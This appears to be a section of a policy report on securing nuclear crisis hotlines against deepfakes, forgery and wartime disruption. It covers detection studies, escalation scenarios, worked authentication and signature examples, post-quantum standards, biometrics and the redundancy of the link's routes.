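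Sinovets says that the campaign included deepfakes, but its best-known visual evidence was cruder. The Russian foreign ministry published a photograph that, as Slovenia's government pointed out, was twelve years old and showed smoke detectors. Other Russian claims about Ukrainian radiological weapons were no better supported. One newspaper article, listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies catalogue *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*, inferred a coming disaster from Ukraine's request for protective clothing and gloves.

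Western governments rejected the story at once. The Washington Times (2022) quoted a senior American military official as saying that the United States watched the matter "very closely on a daily basis". Ukraine invited international nuclear inspectors, who found no sign of undeclared nuclear work at the three sites they visited. Proof of the caller's identity would have made no difference, because everyone knew it was Shoigu and a secure hotline does not stop a caller from lying.

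### How well people and software detect fakes

Tests suggest that a leader can't count on spotting a fake by looking or listening. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024) and found that people classified material correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio and 57% for video, but neither result was clearly better than chance.

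Cloned voices are the most relevant fakes for a telephone call. Barrington, Cooper and Farid, in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), asked listeners to compare pairs of recordings. When one recording was of a real person and the other was an AI copy of that person's voice, listeners thought they were hearing the same speaker about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The recordings were short, and a live conversation gives more chances to notice something odd, as Duda did. But his two callers were human mimics, and he talked to them for eleven and seven minutes.

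Software that detects fakes works well in the laboratory but much worse outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake were 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. These results are at least a year old, and the programs that make fakes have improved since.

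Even a good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose an intelligence agency receives 1,000 clips during a crisis, 100 of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine clips. It will flag 90 fakes and 90 genuine clips, so half of its warnings will be wrong, and it will miss ten fakes. The warnings could help analysts decide what to examine first, but nobody should base a military decision on them.

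### Lin's escalation scenarios

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, has made the most developed argument that such fakes could lead to nuclear war. His article *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026. He first notes that large language models let people with little expertise produce enormous volumes of text, and increasingly pictures and video. He then describes three hypothetical crises: over Taiwan, between the United States and North Korea, and in Europe after a NATO exercise.

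An extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) explains that synthetic material shapes a government's first assessments and briefings in a crisis. Its volume then overloads analysts, who cannot simply ignore "plausible but false leads." With less time to decide, leaders fall back on instinct and bias. As a result, false information about an unlikely event leads to a decision with enormous consequences. In October, Slovic and Lin (2026) added in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems are enough to create this danger.

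The beginning of this chain is supported by the Indian news outlets that broadcast a deepfake during a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour. But Lin also argues that synthetic content often has more impact than traditional intelligence, and the known cases don't show this for governments. In October 2022, American officials trusted their own monitoring over Russia's claims.

There is less evidence that analysts would be overwhelmed. Fakes are cheap to make, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI pushes the cost of convincing disinformation towards zero and makes it much harder for adversaries to verify anything. But no one has measured how analysts cope with large numbers of fakes in a nuclear crisis. Analysts can also use AI to sort the material, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command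 systems may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. For example, a summary of ten reports that all repeat one fake can make the fake look well confirmed.

The last step, from a false belief to a nuclear order, is the weakest. A fake video of a president announcing an attack does not make missiles appear on radar. Lin's list of threats includes manipulated satellite data and synthetic intelligence feeds, which could seem to confirm the attack. But planting those in a military warning system would take the same kind of access as forging a hotline message.

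How far a government could check a fake for itself depends on the crisis. The middle column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Lin's setting | What each side could check | Direct links on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Both have satellites, ships and aircraft in the area | Leaders' line; DTL, at 48 hours' notice |
| United States–North Korea | The United States could check a reported launch; North Korea has few sensors of its own | None |
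| NATO exercise in Europe | Both sides can see the forces move, but not why | Direct Communications Link; line between the Russian General Staff and NATO's commander |

North Korea looks like the most dangerous case. If its government received a false report that American missiles were on their way to kill its leader, it would have little to check the report against and no direct way to ask the United States. The NATO exercise is difficult because the tanks and aircraft would be real, so a fake would only have to supply evidence of hostile intent, such as a recording of a general ordering an invasion. Satellites cannot disprove that intent and only the other government can, so this is where a working hotline would be most useful.

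### Whether checking is enough

Sceptics can point out that governments check warnings, as they did in the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, and that no known fake has led a government to move its nuclear forces. Western governments dismissed the "dirty bomb" story within a day. Rice's officials stopped the impostor who had got through to Zardari. A leader about to start a nuclear war would presumably want more evidence than a video.

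The claim about nuclear forces appears to be correct, but the 2008 call is nearly a counterexample. Pakistan raised the readiness of its air force before it had established who was calling. The two sides had a day to discover the mistake, and they needed a phone call from a third government to do it. They would have had only minutes if a missile had been in flight. Checking also works best for the rich countries that own most of the satellites, and most of the record comes from those countries.

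The list of known hoaxes is also biased, because most became public when comedians posted the recordings. An intelligence service that fooled a president would keep quiet about it, and a president who discovered the deception might do the same. Walker's twenty cases are therefore a minimum. They show that impostors can reach leaders, but not how often more serious impostors have tried or what came of it.

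Even so, the cases do not support treating deepfakes as the main reason for a new hotline, because most of the deception came from human mimics, old footage and a real minister. A hotline could help a government check a suspicious call or video if its officials think to ask, but they can already ask over the existing links.

### When a true message looks fake

Fakes also do harm by making people doubt what is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions in Sudan's civil war, distinguishes deepfakes that people believe from "perceived" deepfakes, which are genuine recordings that people reject as fake.

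An early example comes from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo gave a televised New Year's address at the end of 2018 after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. He looked stiff and unnatural, and opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Forensic tests later found no sign of manipulation.

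In a nuclear crisis, a president could announce on television that the country's forces were standing down, and the adversary might reject a real offer to stop because it suspected a trick. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the 1962 Cuban crisis partly by public broadcast, and neither had to wonder whether the voice on the radio was real. IST's exercise in Geneva suggests that public broadcasts have become a weaker option. The players led four fictional nuclear-armed states through a crisis that began with damaged undersea cables. As their normal links failed, they turned to social media and public addresses, which created new problems of credibility. They also found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. However, the exercise involved a small group of invited experts, and IST is promoting a hotline of its own.

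Leaders can take advantage of doubt, too, by calling genuine recordings of themselves fake. That might help a government back away from a rash threat without losing face, but it would also let a leader deny a promise.

Some remedies for fakes can cause a government to doubt or delay genuine messages. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that technical standards that attach a record of origin to a picture or video could make disinformation more difficult. But once most official recordings carry such a record, a genuine one without it will look suspicious, even if it is missing only because a camera broke or an aide was in a hurry. Stricter screening of calls has a similar drawback. The checks that kept the false Mukherjee from reaching Rice could also have delayed the real one that night, when he might have had something urgent to say.

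## Proving who sent a message

Authentication is proof that a message came from the stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Two hostile governments can authenticate each other's messages without trusting each other, but each must trust its own equipment and staff, and must be sure that the keys it uses to check messages came from the other government. A computer can check a message in a fraction of a second, so authentication, unlike stricter screening of telephone calls, need not delay a genuine message.

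Encryption alone does not prove who sent a message. The one-time tapes of 1963 kept messages secret, but someone who could interrupt the cable might still have changed one. Suppose a message reports 1 missile, and the sender hides each digit by adding a secret random digit and dropping any tens. If the secret digit is 7, the 1 is sent as 8. An interceptor who doesn't know the secret digit but guesses that the original digit is 1 can add 4 to the 8, which makes 12, and pass on a 2. The recipient subtracts 7 from 2, counting back from 0 to 9, and reads a report of 5 missiles.

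### A secret that works once

A one-time authentication code guards against such changes. The sender and recipient share a secret key of two numbers, which they use to calculate a tag, a short number sent with the message. In a small example, they work modulo 101, meaning they divide each result by 101 and keep the remainder. Their key is (17, 42) and the message is the number 23. The sender multiplies the message by the first secret number and adds the second, which gives 17 × 23 + 42 = 433. Dividing by 101 leaves 29, so the sender transmits 23 with the tag 29. The recipient repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match.

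An attacker who has seen this pair may want to send message 24 instead. The pair rules out most keys but leaves 101 of them, one for each possible first number. For example, if the first number is 17, the second must be 42, and if the first is 18, the second must be 19. Each of these keys gives a different tag for message 24, so all tags from 0 to 100 are equally likely. The correct tag is 46, and the attacker has one chance in 101 of guessing it. A faster computer would not help, because the pair contains no more information about the key.

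The sender must never use the key again. If the sender tagged message 24 with the same key, the attacker could subtract 29 from 46 to get the first secret number, 17, and then work out the second. Key reuse has also compromised one-time encryption in practice. During the Second World War, Soviet cipher makers printed some pages of one-time key twice, and American codebreakers in the Venona project used the duplicates to read part of the traffic.

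One chance in 101 is far too high for a hotline. A real system would replace 101 with a 39-digit prime slightly larger than 2<sup>128</sup>, which reduces the chance of a successful forgery to about one in 340 billion billion billion billion. Each number can hold 16 characters of text, so the sender cuts a longer message into blocks, multiplies each block by a successive power of the first secret number, and adds the results and the second secret number. One block records the message's length, so that nobody can add or remove blank blocks unnoticed.

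A letter as long as Khrushchev's of 26 October 1962 would fill about 1,100 blocks. The attacker's chance of forging it grows by at most the same factor, to roughly one in 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>. The tag takes about 16 bytes regardless of the letter's length.

### Delivering the keys

Both governments need the secret numbers before a crisis begins. They can generate the numbers jointly, so that neither depends on the other's random number generator. For the key in the example, Washington could bring (90, 60) and Moscow (28, 83). Adding 90 to 28 and 60 to 83, then dividing each sum by 101, leaves remainders of 17 and 42. Even if someone had tampered with the American generator, nobody could predict the result without knowing the Russian numbers. If separate couriers carry the two sets, a thief has to copy both to work out the key.

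The separately made tapes of 1963 lacked this protection, so a fault in one side's tapes would have exposed everything that side sent.

Storing the keys is no longer difficult. Each message uses 32 bytes of authentication key, so 100 messages a day for ten years would need about 12 megabytes. One-time encryption needs a key as long as the text. If all those messages were as long as Khrushchev's letter, ten years of encryption keys would take up less than 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

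One-time keys suit a nuclear hotline because it has a handful of users who know each other in advance, exchange short texts and already run diplomatic couriers. Many cryptographers distrust such keys. Callas (2025), in *New White Paper*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, calls their kind of security "a glittering thing" that is almost never suitable for the task at hand. That is good advice for most systems, since an online shop can't send a courier to every customer. Washington and Moscow chose one-time keys for a second link as well. According to Crypto Museum, the line between their risk reduction centres, opened in 1988, began with one-time tape.

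CATALINK would also depend on couriers or envoys. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, two leaders could exchange messages only after their governments had swapped keys in person, and a sender would control who could read a message by choosing which keys to use. In a network of nine states, each government would hold eight separate sets of keys. If all nine shared a single key, any member could write in another's name.

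Grosse (2020), a former head of security engineering at Google who designed CATALINK's cryptography, says in *Security Through Simplicity Podcast* that it must also be "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors". One-time codes meet this requirement well because a suspicious government can check the whole method with pencil and paper and write its own software.

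The daily handling of keys needs more care than the mathematics. Crypto Museum lists three American terminals on the Washington–Moscow line: at the Pentagon, the White House and Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's backup site. Each terminal should have its own block of keys, because terminals sharing one stock could use the same key for different messages in the confusion of a crisis. Someone could also copy a key without leaving a trace, so the two governments should replace unused keys on a schedule and whenever either suspects a theft. They should do this in peacetime, because couriers may be unable to travel once fighting starts. The United States and North Korea have no embassies in each other's capitals, so they would have to meet in a third country to exchange keys.

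### Old messages sent again

An attacker can record a message with a valid tag and send it again later without knowing the key, which is called a replay. For example, an attacker might record "We have launched no missiles" on Monday and resend it on Thursday, after a launch. One-time keys offer a simple defence. Each message carries the number of its key, and the recipient's terminal deletes that key after using it, so a second copy fails the check. If the two sides use one key for many messages, the sender must include a running number in the authenticated text, and the recipient's terminal must reject any number it has already accepted.

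Running numbers also show the order of messages and reveal when one is missing. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers could have used them to tell which of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy and to the UN came first, if both had carried numbers from the same series. If message 41 arrives after message 39, the operators know to ask for 40. The terminal should still display 41 immediately, because if it waited for 40, an attacker could silence the line by blocking a single message.

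An attacker who controls part of the route can also delay a message. "Our forces are standing down" might be true when sent and false two hours later, but the message's number and tag would still be correct. The sender should therefore include the time, and the recipient's screen should show how old the message is. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough for this, because it drifts by only a second or so a day and operators can correct it during routine tests. The hotline therefore doesn't need satellite navigation signals, which an enemy could jam.

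In a stricter method, the recipient's terminal sends a random number that the other terminal must include in its authenticated answer. This shows that the answer was created after the number was sent. But the method requires traffic in both directions, so a launch notice shouldn't have to wait for it.

Each message must also name its sender and recipient. Otherwise, an attacker could send Washington's own message back to Washington as if Moscow had written it, unless the two directions used different keys. Short coded notices such as "ATOM 222" especially need all these details, because the same few words could appear in many emergencies.

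Officials could also use one-time secrets on ordinary telephones. If India and Pakistan had held matching printed lists of code words in 2008, Zardari's staff could have asked the caller posing as Mukherjee for the next word. This check would defeat a mimic who had only a telephone number and a plausible story, but it would not stop someone from taking over the call afterward.

### Signatures that anyone can check

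With a shared key, either side can make a valid tag. Moscow knows that a correctly tagged message came from Washington because Moscow did not write it, but it cannot prove this to Beijing. This matters little on a line between two governments, and a leader offering a private concession may even prefer that the recipient cannot prove who sent it.

Authenticating messages with shared keys is a bigger problem on a common channel. A government sending a message to eight others would have to attach eight tags, one for the key it shares with each recipient. It could also send different texts to different members, and none of them could prove that it had.

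A digital signature proves who sent a message by using two related keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the sender starts with two prime numbers. Suppose Washington picks 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, along with 3 for checking signatures, and keeps 7 secret for signing. To sign the message 4, it raises 4 to the seventh power, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Moscow or Beijing can check it by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

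A forger needs the secret number 7. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by the public number 3 and divided by 20. Factoring 33 is easy, so real systems use a product with hundreds of digits. They also sign a short fingerprint calculated from the message instead of the message itself.

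Public keys don't have to stay secret, but an attacker who tricks Moscow into accepting the wrong one can sign messages as Washington. The two governments should therefore still hand over their public keys in person, but only once for each new key. All nine members of a network can check the same signature.

### Which mathematics to rely on

An attacker can't defeat a one-time code by calculation, but every signature method depends on a math problem that is supposed to be too hard for anyone to solve. The two older families that dominate current use are RSA, which depends on factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on a different problem and allow much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both by using quantum physics to run certain calculations far faster, but none exists yet.

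Ordinary computers can already break short RSA keys. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. NIST, the US standards institute, stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013.

By the usual estimates, breaking a 3,072-bit key with known methods takes about 280 trillion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit one.

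A more troubling discovery became public in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal offices had said that such discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid.

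None of them named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available on 4 December, several of which pointed to P-256, a very common elliptic curve. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a later New York Times report that the flaw affects one version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. That is enough reason not to protect a new hotline with elliptic curves alone.

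The replacements are post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. NIST published its first three standards in 2024:

- ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. It does not sign messages.
- ML-DSA is the main standard for signatures. Like ML-KEM, it relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find a grid point close to a given position.
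- SLH-DSA is a slower, bulkier signature standard. It relies on hash functions, the formulas that calculate a message's fingerprint.

NIST has also chosen FN-DSA, a more compact lattice signature. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new.

That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards, and that older attacks, though also impractical, still need much less computation.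 Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic's three accompanying papers support the security of lattice methods.

But the attack exploits the regular structure that makes these standards efficient, and the panel expects people to improve the attack soon. It recommends that organisations keep moving to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each system can support. It also encourages designers to combine methods based on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

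The size of a signature matters on a slow emergency radio, though it hardly matters on a satellite link. The table assumes the radio carries 300 bits a second.

| Method | What a forger needs | Bytes added | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | A stolen key | 16 | Under half a second |
| Elliptic curve P-256 | A quantum computer, or possibly the new flaw | 64 | 2 seconds |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | A quantum computer or a much better factoring method | 384 | 10 seconds |
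| ML-DSA, highest level | A far better attack on lattices | 4,627 | 2 minutes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | A break of its hash function | 7,856 | 3.5 minutes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest at highest level | A break of its hash function | 29,792 | 13 minutes |

Two minutes is much of the time a president has to decide under attack, and thirteen would use all of it. One-time codes are therefore best for missile notices and for any link that must work over weak radio. Signatures are worth adding on a common channel, where members need to prove to one another what somebody wrote. If the one-time keys might run out, the two governments can keep one long-lived shared key in reserve and calculate tags from it with a hash function. The security of these tags relies on a mathematical assumption, but not one about factoring, elliptic curves or lattices.

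Rivals may also distrust each other's standards. Russia and China have their own, and might suspect that the NSA knows a secret weakness in any method it recommends. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the flaws that the AI companies reported, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer. To address this suspicion, the sides can attach two signatures to each message, one using each side's preferred method, so that a forger would have to break both.

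However, a fault in either method could make a genuine message fail a check, so the terminal should still display a message that passes only one, with a clear warning. One-time codes avoid the argument over standards.

Most organisations take years to replace weak methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June order gave US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until 2031 for signatures. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that can't yet change. A hotline with only two ends could switch much sooner if both governments agree in advance how to replace a method.

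Secrecy is more urgent than signing in one respect, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them after a breakthrough in codebreaking. A forged signature is useful only while the recipient still accepts the old key.

### Checking the leader's body

A valid tag or signature shows that someone had the key, which may not have been the president. Biometric checks, which recognise a person by physical features, are meant to close that gap. Steins proposes that the device at each end scan the sender before it transmits a critical message, and compares four methods for this purpose:

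| Biometric | Security level | Viability across states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Retina or iris scan | High | Medium | Low |
| Fingerprint | Medium–high | High | Medium–low |
| Facial recognition | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Security here means how well a method confirms someone's identity, and misuse means how easily an attacker could exploit the method. The ratings are broad judgements without measured error rates, so designers can use them to narrow the choice of method but not to set a specification.

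Voiceprints deserve their poor rating because an attacker can clone a leader's voice from hours of clear public recordings. Software may detect clones better than human listeners do, but a hotline gains little by relying on such software.

Fingerprints are less safe than the table suggests for people who are photographed constantly. In 2014 the German security researcher Jan Krissler announced that he had reconstructed the thumbprint of Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, from photographs of her hand. Irises are harder to copy, but a copied iris is a lasting problem because a government can't replace it the way it can replace a stolen key.

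If Moscow, rather than Washington, checked an American president's iris scan, it would need a stored record of the iris to compare it with. Few governments would give a rival such data, which could help it fool other biometric locks or perhaps learn about the leader's health. In February 2022 President Macron refused a Russian COVID test before meeting Putin, and Reuters reported that his staff did not want Russia to obtain his DNA. Steins acknowledges that rivals may find biometric checks intrusive. Moscow would also receive the scan as data, so it would still need a tag or signature to know that nobody had copied or replaced it.

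The other option is to compare the scan inside the president's own terminal and use a match to unlock the key, so no biometric data leaves the country. This protects the sender against a thief or a disloyal operator, but it gives the other government no new evidence, since that government has to trust that the lock works. Each government can adopt this lock without negotiating it.

Biometric scans can't detect coercion. An iris scanner would still accept a president held at gunpoint, and a fingerprint lock can be opened with an unconscious person's finger. A duress code, a second password that looks normal but secretly raises an alarm, could help if the alarm went to the president's own security staff. If it went to the adversary, that government would learn of a coup and might take advantage of it. Requiring a second official to approve each message makes coercion harder, but that official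 may be unreachable.

The strongest objection to tying the hotline to the leader's body is that a deputy may need to use it. A leader may be ill, dead or out of contact, as Bush was when Putin tried to reach him on 11 September 2001, and a lock that only the leader could open would shut out a successor who needed the line. In *hotline*, a public proof of concept for CATALINK, the programmer n2vi proposes restricting the system to heads of government and their official backups in the line of succession. n2vi argues that any doubt about who spoke for a country in a crisis would "undermine and negate the entire concept".

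A country could enroll the leader's backups in its own terminal, but giving a rival their biometric scans would also give it a list of the people to kill first. Keys can instead belong to an office and pass to whoever legally takes over. The United States already does something similar for nuclear orders, with the president using a code from a card to prove identity. A biometric lock can be a useful addition to a terminal if a deputy has a documented way to open it without the leader.

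### A genuine message can still be false

Even perfect authentication proves only where a message came from. A signature on Shoigu's "dirty bomb" claim would have been stronger proof that he made it, but the claim would still have been false. An honest sender can also be wrong. If the Russian officers on the Syrian deconfliction line in 2018 did not know who the attackers were, a signed assurance from them would have been as unreliable as a spoken one.

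A valid key also does not show who is in charge. In August 1991 the leaders of an attempted coup held Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea and cut off his telephones. A correctly encrypted message from the Moscow terminal that week would have shown that the sender controlled the terminal, but not that he or she had any right to speak for the Soviet Union. Less dramatic cases are more common. On the night of 24 October 1973, while Nixon slept, Kissinger and other officials drafted the American reply to Brezhnev and sent it in Nixon's name, and any system of keys would have accepted it as a presidential message.

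Cryptography can't show a leader's state of mind either. In the last days of Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was worried about Nixon's judgement and reportedly told commanders to check unusual White House orders with him first. Nixon's codes would still have authenticated his orders as usual.

Signatures may discourage lying slightly, because the recipient can later show other governments who made the false promise. But they will hardly deter a leader planning a surprise attack. A tired official might also see the word "verified" on the screen and assume that the contents are true. The terminal should instead display only what the check has established: which terminal sent the message, when it was sent, and that the text is unchanged.

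## Keeping the link working during a war

In a war between two states that share a hotline, either side might cut the line on purpose or destroy it while aiming at something else. Walker and Wehsener point out that military communications are among the first targets in a conflict, and a hotline may share cables, satellites or buildings with them.

The Washington–Moscow hotline has two satellite circuits and a fibre-optic cable, so no single break between the capitals can disable it. But its American terminals, at the Pentagon, the White House and Raven Rock, lie within about 100 kilometres of one another. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, wrote in 1987 that the hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides refrained from attacking the capitals. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology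 for Global Security, quotes the passage and sets out the fullest design for CATALINK, IST's proposed last-resort hotline.

### What could cut the line

| Threat | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cable damage | Several cables with separate landing points, plus radio or satellite | Repair ships may be unable to sail in wartime |
| Satellite loss | Satellites in different orbits, spare ground stations | One nuclear burst in space can damage many satellites |
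| Jamming | Changing frequencies, narrow beams, slower transmission | A strong jammer close to the receiver |
| Cyber attack | Very little software, different equipment on each route | Insiders and stolen keys |
| Electromagnetic pulse (EMP) | Metal enclosures, surge filters, independent power | Unprotected relays and the public grid |
| Destruction of terminals | Distant or mobile spares | The leader may be dead or unable to reach one |

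Two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other in November 2024, and repairs took roughly ten days. That delay is a nuisance in peacetime, when other cables can carry the traffic, but it is far too long in a nuclear crisis. Capacity on a second cable helps only if that cable takes a different path. Two companies may sell circuits that run through the same landing station, so the designer needs a map of each circuit's physical route.

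An attacker can disable a satellite link by attacking its ground equipment. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of ground modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network by sending them destructive commands. The satellite kept working. A hotline that uses the same modem at every ground station could fail in the same way, however many satellites it has.

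Walker and Wehsener warn that a faction opposed to negotiations could also sabotage its own government's link. They add that many states consider it a greater risk for a sensitive message to be intercepted than not to arrive. Extra routes need not increase the risk of interception if the terminal encrypts messages before sending them, because the routes then carry only scrambled data. But each extra terminal does increase it, because it is another place where someone could read the unencrypted text.

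### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes more than 30 kilometres up can disrupt electronics across a region the size of a continent. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and the moving electrons give off a powerful pulse of radio energy. *Effects of Electromagnetic Pulses on Communication Infrastructure* (2024), by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes three phases:

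- E1 arrives almost instantly and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. It can short-circuit computers, routers and ordinary network cables.
- E2 resembles a lightning strike. Radio masts usually have some protection against lightning, but their antennas, power lines and links to other stations can still fail.
- E3 can last for minutes. Its slow currents build up in long cables and can damage the transformers that feed the power grid.

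A nuclear explosion near the ground produces a more local electromagnetic pulse than one at high altitude, though power lines can carry the surge farther. Pulse protection does not help a station that the blast destroys.

Smaller electromagnetic pulses can be generated without a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* describes sources that run on powerful batteries or reactive chemicals. According to Steins, several states already have such weapons and could use them early in a conflict. The victim might then find a hotline terminal dead, with no sign of an explosion, and have to guess whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

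Fibre-optic cable resists the pulse better than copper because glass does not conduct electricity. But an undersea cable needs a powered amplifier, called a repeater, every 60 to 70 kilometres. A 6,000-kilometre Atlantic crossing has about 90 of them, powered from stations on shore. Studies suggest that undersea cables can withstand solar storms, which have effects similar to those of E3, so the power supply on land is the more likely weak point.

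A nuclear explosion at high altitude can also leave radiation trapped around the Earth, which damages satellites over weeks or months. The United States learned this from its Starfish Prime test in July 1962, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation later crippled several satellites, including Telstar, the first to relay live television across the Atlantic.

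Engineers can protect a terminal from an electromagnetic pulse by putting it in a sealed metal enclosure with a filter on every wire that enters. They can use fibre for the data connection and store spare parts inside. The terminal also needs its own generator or batteries, since the grid may be down long after the pulse ends. Shielding can deteriorate, for example when a door seal corrodes or a technician drills a hole for a new cable, so a specification should require regular tests of the finished enclosure.

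### Why a slow text link can survive

Nuclear explosions also disturb the atmosphere through which radio signals travel. *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero, 2019) reports that in American nuclear tests, very low frequency signals that follow the ground kept working, while higher frequency signals that bounce off the upper atmosphere could black out for minutes, hours or days. Satellite links at extremely high frequencies, above 30 gigahertz, lost contact for only a few minutes.

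None of these choices is ideal for a hotline. Very low frequency signals travel thousands of kilometres, but transmitting them requires enormous antennas, so armed forces mostly use them for one-way orders to submarines. Two governments that each own such a transmitter could in principle answer one another, although the stations would be busy and would be priority targets for the enemy. Extremely high frequencies allow two-way contact in narrow beams that are hard to jam or detect, but they depend on satellites.

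The American military satellite links that Guerrero describes run at up to 19,200 bits per second in good conditions and 75 under stress. The slower rate makes the signal easier to pick out from noise or jamming because each bit lasts 256 times as long, so a transmitter of the same power delivers 256 times as much energy per bit.

A message of 500 characters is enough for about 80 words. At eight bits per character it comes to 4,000 bits, which take about 53 seconds to send at 75 bits per second. These illustrative figures compare it with other things a leader might want to send:

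| Content | Bits | Time at 75 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| "ATOM 222" with a 16-byte authentication code | 192 | 3 seconds |
| 500 characters of text | 4,000 | 53 seconds |
| The same text as compressed speech | 86,000 | 19 minutes |
| Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 | 141,000 | 31 minutes |
| A small photograph (100 kilobytes) | 800,000 | 3 hours |

Such a link therefore can't carry a conversation, but it can deliver a short written offer or warning in about a minute. A real system would be slower. It might double the number of bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and the 500 characters would then take nearly two minutes to send. UTF-8, the most common text encoding, uses two bytes for each Russian letter and one for each English letter, so a Russian message would take twice as long as an English one of the same length unless the designers chose a more compact code.

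### What spare routes buy

Suppose, for illustration, that a hotline has five routes and each has a 30% chance of surviving the first day of a war. Nobody knows the real figure. If the routes fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 17%, which leaves an 83% chance that at least one works. Reaching 99% would take thirteen routes.

The hard part is making the routes fail independently. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a single high-altitude explosion disables all five routes, and that otherwise each has a 75% chance of surviving. Each route still has a 30% chance of surviving overall, but the chance that at least one works is 40%, compared with 83% if they failed independently. Adding a hundred more routes with the same weakness could not raise it above 40%. If the only shared weakness is that three of the routes are cables with the same landing station, and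 so survive or fail together, those three count as one route and the chance that at least one of the five works is 66%.

A few routes that fail for different reasons, such as one fibre cable, one satellite link and one low-frequency radio, are therefore better than many similar ones. Strengthening the routes also helps. If protection raised each route's chance of working from 30% to 50%, five independent routes would give a 97% chance that at least one works. Adding two more routes at 30% instead would give 92%.

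The link also depends on the terminals. If the terminal at each end has an 80% chance of surviving, the whole link has a 53% chance, down from 83% for the routes alone. In that case, spending on a second terminal far from the capital may do more good than spending on another satellite circuit.

A mesh network, in which nodes pass messages along many alternative paths, makes better use of spare equipment than separate lines do. If a route has ten relays in a row, each with a 90% chance of surviving, all ten survive only 35% of the time. With two separate chains of ten, the chance that at least one stays intact is 58%. If the same twenty relays are connected so that each can reach both relays at the next step, the message gets through unless both relays at the same step fail, and the chance rises to 90%.

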